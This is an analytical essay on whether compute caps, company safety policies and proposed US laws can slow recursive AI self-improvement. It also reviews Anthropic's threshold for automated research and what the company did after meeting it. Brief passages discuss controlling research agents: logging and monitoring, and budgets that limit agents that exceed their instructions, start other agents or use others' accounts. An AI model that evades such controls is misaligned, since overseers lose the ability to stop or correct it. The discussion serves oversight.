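Even a model that willingly helps with AI research only produces proposals, and testing them takes research compute. A limit on that compute restricts both people and AI agents, whatever the source of the idea they are testing. The more that faster thinking can replace experiments, the less the limit slows self-improvement.

### Why ideas need testing

Nobody can reliably tell whether a proposed change to a training method will produce a better model just by reading the proposal. So a developer trains one small model with the change and another without it, compares them, and repeats the comparison at larger sizes if the result looks good.

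The larger tests matter because some ideas help only at large scale. Epoch AI cites multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that part of a language model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers saw little benefit because they tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern. It became crucial as models grew. A developer that could run only small experiments would have had little reason to adopt it.

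Developers use most of their research and development computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of this computing power for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product. A limit on the size of final runs would therefore leave most research computing unrestricted.

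### Two models of research speed

Ryan Greenblatt's model, which Kwa used to convert faster researchers into faster research, has two inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives it as

progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour, research compute and the pace of progress all start at 1. Labour measures how fast people work, not how many there are. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that a value of 4 means AI helps a company as much as if its technical staff worked four times as fast. Hiring four times as many people would achieve less, because large teams lose time to coordination.

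If labour and research compute both rise fourfold, progress is 4 times as fast. If labour rises fourfold while a cap holds compute at its starting level, progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.14, times as fast. If compute rises fourfold while labour stays at its starting level, progress is about 1.87 times as fast.

In this example, the cap nearly halves the developer's pace, but adding labour always speeds up progress. If labour rises a hundredfold while compute stays at 1, progress is 12.6 times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, a cap therefore slows recursive self-improvement but does not block it.

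A *bottleneck model*, in which the two inputs replace each other poorly, gives a very different answer:

progress = 1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45/research compute)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 55 for people's work and 45 for running experiments. Faster labour shortens only the 55 days. Even if people's work took no time, the project would still take 45 days, so faster labour can make it at most 100/45, or about 2.22, times as fast.

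| Labour | Research compute | Pace in Greenblatt's model | Pace in the bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.14 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.87 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 1 | 12.6 | 2.20 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 2.22 |

The ceiling in the bottleneck model limits the speed of research, not what the research can eventually achieve. A developer with capped compute can keep improving its models at up to 2.22 times the old pace, so the loop stays recursive in the weak sense, but the rounds of improvement can't keep getting faster.

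The models also differ on how much research compute would have to be cut to cancel out AI's help. If AI has raised labour tenfold, progress in the bottleneck model returns to its old pace when research compute is cut to about 48% of its starting level. In Greenblatt's model, it has to be cut to 6%.

### How well labour replaces experiments

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour replaces compute in AI research, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues describe Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive.

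If compute were a severe bottleneck, faster labour should do little to speed up progress while compute grows at its usual rate. Anthropic's recent record offers an indirect test of this. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that faster labour has already made progress there about twice as fast, and that this rules out the strongest bottleneck views. He adds that it doesn't rule out bottlenecks that take effect somewhat later, the kind he always considered most plausible.

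A doubling of research speed is still compatible with the bottleneck model above. If Anthropic's compute grows at its usual rate, a doubling takes 3.5 times the labour in Greenblatt's model and 11 times in the bottleneck model. Outsiders don't know how much Anthropic's labour has increased. Kwa estimates a factor of 2.5, which is closer to Greenblatt's figure, while staff have informally reported about 12, which is closer to the bottleneck model's. Cotra's estimate of 10 doesn't help decide between the models, because she derived it from a formula much like Greenblatt's.

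With compute at 1, the bottleneck model limits the speedup in algorithmic progress to 2.22 times. If algorithms are now improving three times as fast as before, which is the top of Cotra's range, then either the model is wrong or Anthropic has added research compute faster than usual.

Spending patterns are also evidence about the exponents in Greenblatt's model, because in a model of this form a company that spends efficiently divides its money between labour and compute in proportion to their exponents. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Taken literally, that estimate would put labour's exponent near 0.33 instead of 0.55. A hundredfold rise in labour under a compute cap would then make progress 4.6 times as fast, instead of 12.6 times.

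The progress of companies that are short of compute doesn't show how fast a leading developer would move under a compute cap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that having less compute makes experiments harder to run. But companies with less compute can also learn from the leaders' published ideas and from the outputs of the leaders' models, whereas a capped leader would have nobody ahead of it to copy.

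The effect of compute limits may also change as models improve. If agents learn to predict which small results will hold up at full size, a developer will need fewer experiments.

### How much of Anthropic's speed-up came from compute

METR tentatively estimated that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up. Tadepalli argues that much of that effect comes from research compute. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, which makes each extra experiment more valuable. A company then has reason to buy more compute until the value of another experiment falls back to its cost. In Greenblatt's model, if the price of compute stays constant, research compute should rise by the same factor as labour.

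AI would then account for 55% of the explained speed-up and research compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the resulting split of the whole speed-up as 44% for AI, 36% for research compute and 20% unexplained.

This is inferred from Anthropic's incentives, not measured from its spending. Tadepalli notes that METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not compute for experiments. He also quotes staff METR interviewed. One said they could "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another reported being limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

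Tadepalli concedes that the price of compute is unlikely to stay constant. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them away from training and customers, and each additional chip may cost it more. Anthropic would then add less research compute, and a larger share of the credit would go to AI. But he calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute.

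Anthropic might instead have been slow to move compute into research. For this to restore the 80% figure, it would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because dividing up compute is among the decisions that leading developers watch most closely. The 80% figure would also hold if labour had about 90% of the weight in the model, but the spending estimates suggest a weight below 55%.

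Davidson contradicts Tadepalli's premise, writing that only labour has accelerated and that the growth of compute has not. Both could be right if Anthropic's total compute grew at its usual rate while research took a larger share, but outsiders lack the figures to check. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish detailed spending on experiments, among other data. If nostalgebraist is right that the speed-up came mainly from reasoning training, AI labour and extra research compute both explain less of it.

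Tadepalli also suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effect of the extra experiments, because they became worth running only once AI had sped up the researchers. If so, the disagreement is partly about how to divide the credit. The amount of progress a developer would lose matters more for judging a cap. In the fourfold example, the developer would fall from 4 times the old pace to 2.14 times without its extra compute, and to 1.87 times without its AI. Either restriction would remove more than half of the speed-up, regardless of how the credit is divided.

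Tadepalli concludes that his result supports limits on research compute, such as those proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. METR's findings seem to conflict with his conclusion. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Barlark specifies that this finding covered compute for experiments.

But METR was assessing a company that is free to get more compute. Such a company can buy more compute when it hits a bottleneck, which is how Tadepalli explains the finding, but a cap would prevent that. METR's redacted analysis of bottlenecks might show how much Anthropic depends on extra compute.

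### How better algorithms loosen a cap

A fixed cap on computing power becomes looser as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of ability, so if efficiency triples, the same result takes a third of the compute.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a standard measure of prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates for the whole process of building a model, rather than pretraining alone, include 3.5-fold and tenfold a year.

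If compute efficiency improved threefold a year, a developer with a fixed compute allowance could after two years get results that once took nine times as much compute. If it improved tenfold a year, the developer could get results that once took a hundred times as much. If the compute needed for experiments fell at the same rate as the compute needed for training, even the bottleneck model's ceiling would rise, from 2.22 to 20 times the old pace after two years of threefold gains.

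In practice, the compute needed for each experiment probably doesn't fall that fast. Researchers want to know how a change will work in the next model, which is usually larger than the last, so they tend to use the compute they save to run bigger tests.

Efficiency gains may also depend on scale. According to Epoch AI, much of the measured improvement might come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger. A developer that could not scale up its runs would benefit less from these changes. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues estimates that pretraining efficiency has grown 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over two years, those rates compound to 2.25-fold and 6.25-fold gains.

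Epoch AI also suggests that most software progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. It warns that existing estimates of this progress could change by nearly a factor of ten if some of their assumptions were relaxed. Keeping a compute cap equally tight would therefore require lowering it every year without knowing by how much. If software progress is threefold per year, the cap would have to fall by two thirds each year.

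Two effects work against this loosening. Efficiency gains come from research, so a cap that slows research also slows the loosening. A fixed cap also leaves the developer further and further below the compute it would otherwise have had. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the total stock of AI chips. If a developer would have kept up with this growth but its research compute is frozen, after two years it has about an eleventh of the research compute it would otherwise have had. In Greenblatt's model, with labour unchanged, this reduces the pace of research to 34% of what it would have been.

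### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Under a cap, progress could gradually slow or continue to speed up. The outcome depends on how strongly better models lead to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff and training compute. In their model, this happens when

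return to research × response of research to AI ability × response of AI ability to algorithms > 1

Each factor is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, after accounting for how past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find.

Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models good enough to increase research effort by 0.5%, and each 1% of extra effort eventually yields a 1.2% gain in efficiency. The first gain of 1% then leads to a second of 0.6%, a third of 0.36% and so on. The gains shrink because the product, 0.5 × 1.2, is below 1, and they would grow if it were above 1.

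Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI ability, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, but this figure is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which are often unreliable. The effect has also been growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

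An effect of 9% against a threshold of 15% corresponds to a product of about 0.6, as in the example. If feedback stays at that strength, the gains of 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on add up to 2.5, so AI eventually multiplies the growth that comes from outside inputs by 2.5. Freezing those inputs removes the growth that AI multiplies, so progress gradually slows.

If the feedback exceeds the threshold, a cap on compute may no longer be enough to stop the acceleration. In Greenblatt's model, 1% more labour always produces about 0.55% more progress, so a strong enough loop can keep accelerating with fixed compute. In the bottleneck model, 1% more labour produces only about 0.11% more progress once labour has risen tenfold, and about 0.01% once it has risen a hundredfold, so the feedback eventually falls below the threshold and the acceleration ends.

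Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a *growth spurt*. A growth spurt can happen without a cap if AI speeds up only some parts of training, because the other parts then make up a growing share of the cost. Some parts also have natural limits. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

A cap also interrupts a second feedback loop, in which better models earn more money, which buys more compute, which helps produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual companies. Interrupting this loop may be a cap's most reliable effect, because it doesn't depend on how well labour replaces experiments.

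Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, say in a note for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence overwhelming for any particular bottleneck, including a shortage of experiments, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if the feedback never became self-sustaining.

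### An agent's budget and a company's cap

A budget for one agent restricts research much less than a cap on the company that runs it. The RSIGym agents left part of their budgets unspent, both before and after the experimenters doubled the amount. A tighter budget would limit what one agent can test, but the company can start more agents, and a thousand agents with $500 a day each can spend $500,000 a day. Staff can also use their own budgets to run experiments that an agent proposes.

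An agent's budget is more useful against an agent that exceeds its instructions. It limits the size of any unauthorised training run, as long as the agent can't start other agents with their own budgets or use someone else's account.

A company-wide cap on research compute covers staff and agents together, so starting more agents doesn't allow more experiments. But the company has to separate research from other work. Once it has used up its research allowance, it could class an experiment as product development, or test a new method on a model it was going to train for customers anyway. A cap on all the company's compute would avoid this problem but would also limit how many customers it can serve.

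The rule must also specify whether running the agents counts as research. If it does, agents and experiments compete for the same chips. In Greenblatt's model, if agents supply all the labour and their output rises in proportion to their compute, the company does best by giving 55% of the compute to agents and 45% to experiments. Labour can then grow only as models get more done with the same compute. This is a much tighter limit than a cap on experiments alone. Even so, a model that does four times as much work per unit of compute would make research progress 2.14 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute developers use to run models for research, so nobody outside the companies can say how much difference including the agents would make.

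Even a strict cap on one company leaves a lot of computing power available elsewhere. Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A capped developer could pay an outside firm to run experiments unless the rule covers rented and contracted computing. Its competitors could also buy the chips it no longer needs. A cap that only one company adopts therefore slows that company but shifts some of the work of building successor systems to its competitors.

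## Restrictions that bind the developers themselves

Agents can work on a company's next model before any public release, so a rule affects this route to self-improvement only if it covers what happens inside the company. Developers have written some such rules for themselves, and members of the US Congress have proposed others.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks sets a threshold for automated AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company can reach this threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

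1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and also twice as fast as in its best sustained period without such help, covering at least three generations of models.
2. Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

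The doubling refers to the rate of progress, not to how much each researcher gets done. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double that rate has to bring two normal years of gains, or about 81-fold. If compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

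Anthropic narrowed the definition in July. If discoveries became so much harder to find that progress would halve without AI, and AI restored the old pace, the company would not count this as dramatic acceleration. Agents would be contributing a great deal, but the trend might stay steady. A developer could therefore hand much of its research to agents without reaching the threshold, as long as the agents could not replace the whole research staff.

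### Whether Anthropic has reached it

On 2 November, Anthropic wrote in the amended prospectus for its sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes another version, filed on 10 November, in which Anthropic said it had determined "that we have met this threshold". The company based this determination on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

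A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. A sceptic might discount the filing because a prospectus also promotes the company. This objection appears in IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the 2 November version.

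An earlier outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Reviewing the August report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

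Cotra went further on 6 November, four days before Anthropic's determination, and concluded from METR's later assessment that the company had already crossed the dramatic-acceleration threshold. Her summary of the policy compares current progress with the fastest earlier rate, but not with the rate that would be expected today without AI.

That comparison is harder to satisfy. METR's main estimates put progress at 1.9 times the old pace with AI and 1.2 times without it, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double the pace without AI. METR's uncertainty range includes that figure. But based on its central estimates, Anthropic appears to have been close to the threshold on observed progress and to have needed its forecasts to cross it.

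One good reason to let forecasts count is that benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research has happened. Anthropic admitted in its 2 November filing that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic had METR leave its forecasts for future models out of the public assessment. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company to see the full evidence.

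### What Anthropic has to do now

Meeting the threshold doesn't remove any of Claude's permissions. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and a better internal search for jailbreaks.

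Of these measures, the logs would do the most to control the successor route, because staff who notice an agent misbehaving can stop it, but they do little to slow an agent that is doing its job. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished the jailbreak work in October. That work concerns the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons, and does not affect whether Claude helps to build its successor.

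The policy is firmer about disclosure and requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers a model past the threshold and the redactions would keep readers from judging its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. The reviewer can criticise the company but cannot stop a training run. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether to proceed. If they rely heavily on the argument that other developers would create similar risks anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

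Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry would restrict agents more. It recommends that developers show their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on their own, which would probably require dividing up access inside the company, restricting what models can do and reviewing their code. It also recommends controls that bind even the chief executive, and security at about level 4 on RAND's scale. But Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

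Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, while Anthropic's own precautions are weaker. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

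These promises would rarely apply, because Anthropic would struggle to show that nobody else is close. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". Anthropic would also need the kind of evidence about competitors that it redacts from reports on itself.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a commitment to pause in earlier versions of Anthropic's policy. Under that rule, Anthropic would have stopped training a sufficiently capable model unless it could be certain the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company dropped the commitment in its February 2026 rewrite.

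Anthropic may yet limit its agents' authority, which its present policy does not do. It is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, and it told investors that it does not intend to let Claude design and develop frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. IT之家 reports that the company may revise its policy to keep frontier development under human control.

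### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI tracks three categories of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind defines *critical capability levels* for areas that include machine-learning research. At these levels, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further precautions. The table compares these policies, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) describes them, with Anthropic's current policy.

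| Policy and threshold | Required response | Effect on agents inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *High* (a significant increase in existing risks) | Security controls during development, and safeguards before deployment | Little, because security is compatible with internal research |
| OpenAI, *Critical* (a new kind of severe threat) | Safeguards during development, even without plans to release the model | Could restrict them, depending on the safeguards |
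| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Precautions against the risk, with conditions for halting development | Could restrict them, depending on the precautions |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Logging, security research, tests and reports | No automatic loss of permissions |

OpenAI's Critical threshold comes closest to a rule for the successor route, because it applies whether or not the company plans to release the model. But a safeguard need not limit what an agent may do. For example, OpenAI could monitor the agent more closely and let it keep launching experiments.

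Of the twelve company policies METR compared, eight included conditions for halting development. Only five of those eight also covered automated AI research: the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Magic, a smaller AI company. Anthropic has since made its commitment to halt depend on its competitors, which leaves four. While it lasted, a halt would block the successor route inside a company, but the company itself usually judges whether the conditions for halting are met.

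### What the law adds

California already gives such policies some legal force. A state law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework for their most advanced models and comply with it, but a framework that promises little imposes few obligations. Anthropic also meets legal requirements through documents that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking a promise in that policy would not necessarily break the law.

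By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how much of a company's internal activity they would regulate.

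Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If the regulator refused, the developer could still use the model internally to build its successor, unless the government also used its blocking power to stop internal use.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it contains no general limit on internal research. If an evaluation under the act found a model dangerous, the government could still issue an order blocking it, but the order would slow self-improvement only if it covered use inside the company.

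The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit would apply directly to the successor route, whether people or agents did the research. A compute cap is hard to enforce because regulators must decide which of a company's computers are doing research, and a limit on capability growth would avoid that problem.

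Regulators would instead have to measure how fast capabilities are growing. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely with the method of analysis, so a company accused of exceeding a limit of 1.5 times could easily dispute the finding. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start. At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic would make nearly three years of progress in that time.

### Telling self-improvement from routine development

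A rule against recursive self-improvement also needs a definition that distinguishes such improvement from ordinary development work. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write code for the next.

A rule that covered any contribution by AI would restrict much of today's programming, including AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training, while a rule that covered only full autonomy might apply to nobody. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. This is far more than routine assistance but less than full autonomy.

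The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, began a project on the risks of recursive self-improvement in August 2026 with an initial grant of $875,000. *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states that there is no agreement on which signs of self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. IST expects self-improvement to build up gradually through better models, tools and ways of connecting agents, rather than through a single breakthrough.

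If that is right, testing each new model could miss much of the change, as harness improvements with frozen weights have already shown. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the project's director, Krystal Jackson, asks a more useful question for restrictions, which is what configurations call for stronger safeguards. A regulator could, for example, treat an agent that proposes training changes differently from one that can also launch the runs, score the results and install the best version, even if both use the same model. The two agents differ in their permissions, which are much easier to inspect than a company's rate of progress.

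### The argument from rivals

Developers' main argument against restricting themselves is that others will continue. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

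The argument is strong when the restriction would slow the developer considerably. A developer that gave up AI help altogether could lose a lead of several months within a year, along with some of its influence over how others behave.

If one company held back, part of its work would probably move to rivals and the rest would slow. Competitors are already working as fast as they can, so they would speed up only if they gained something from its decision, such as its customers, staff or unused chips. They could also have less to copy from the leader. Nobody has measured how much of the work would move and how much would slow.

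The argument is also weaker against restrictions that place little burden on developers. Requiring a person to approve each very large training run might add only hours to a project that takes months. Anthropic accepts this distinction to some extent. According to Mowshowitz, it is willing to host outside evaluators unilaterally but wants other measures for slowing the frontier to apply across the industry.

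Financial interest is another reason for caution about the argument from rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A company in that position has a reason to find the argument convincing, though the argument could still be correct.

If it is correct, it supports rules that bind everyone. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. In September, several AI company leaders called for slower progress. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that awarded the grant for Jackson's project, still criticised the companies for pursuing fully autonomous research, calling it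 "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

For a coordinated slowdown, each company would need to know that the others were complying, but the companies keep the relevant evidence secret, partly to avoid helping one another. Government evaluators working inside each company, as the SAFE AI Act draft proposes, could check compliance without passing one developer's methods to another. An American law could place evaluators inside American companies, but checking developers in China would take an agreement between governments.
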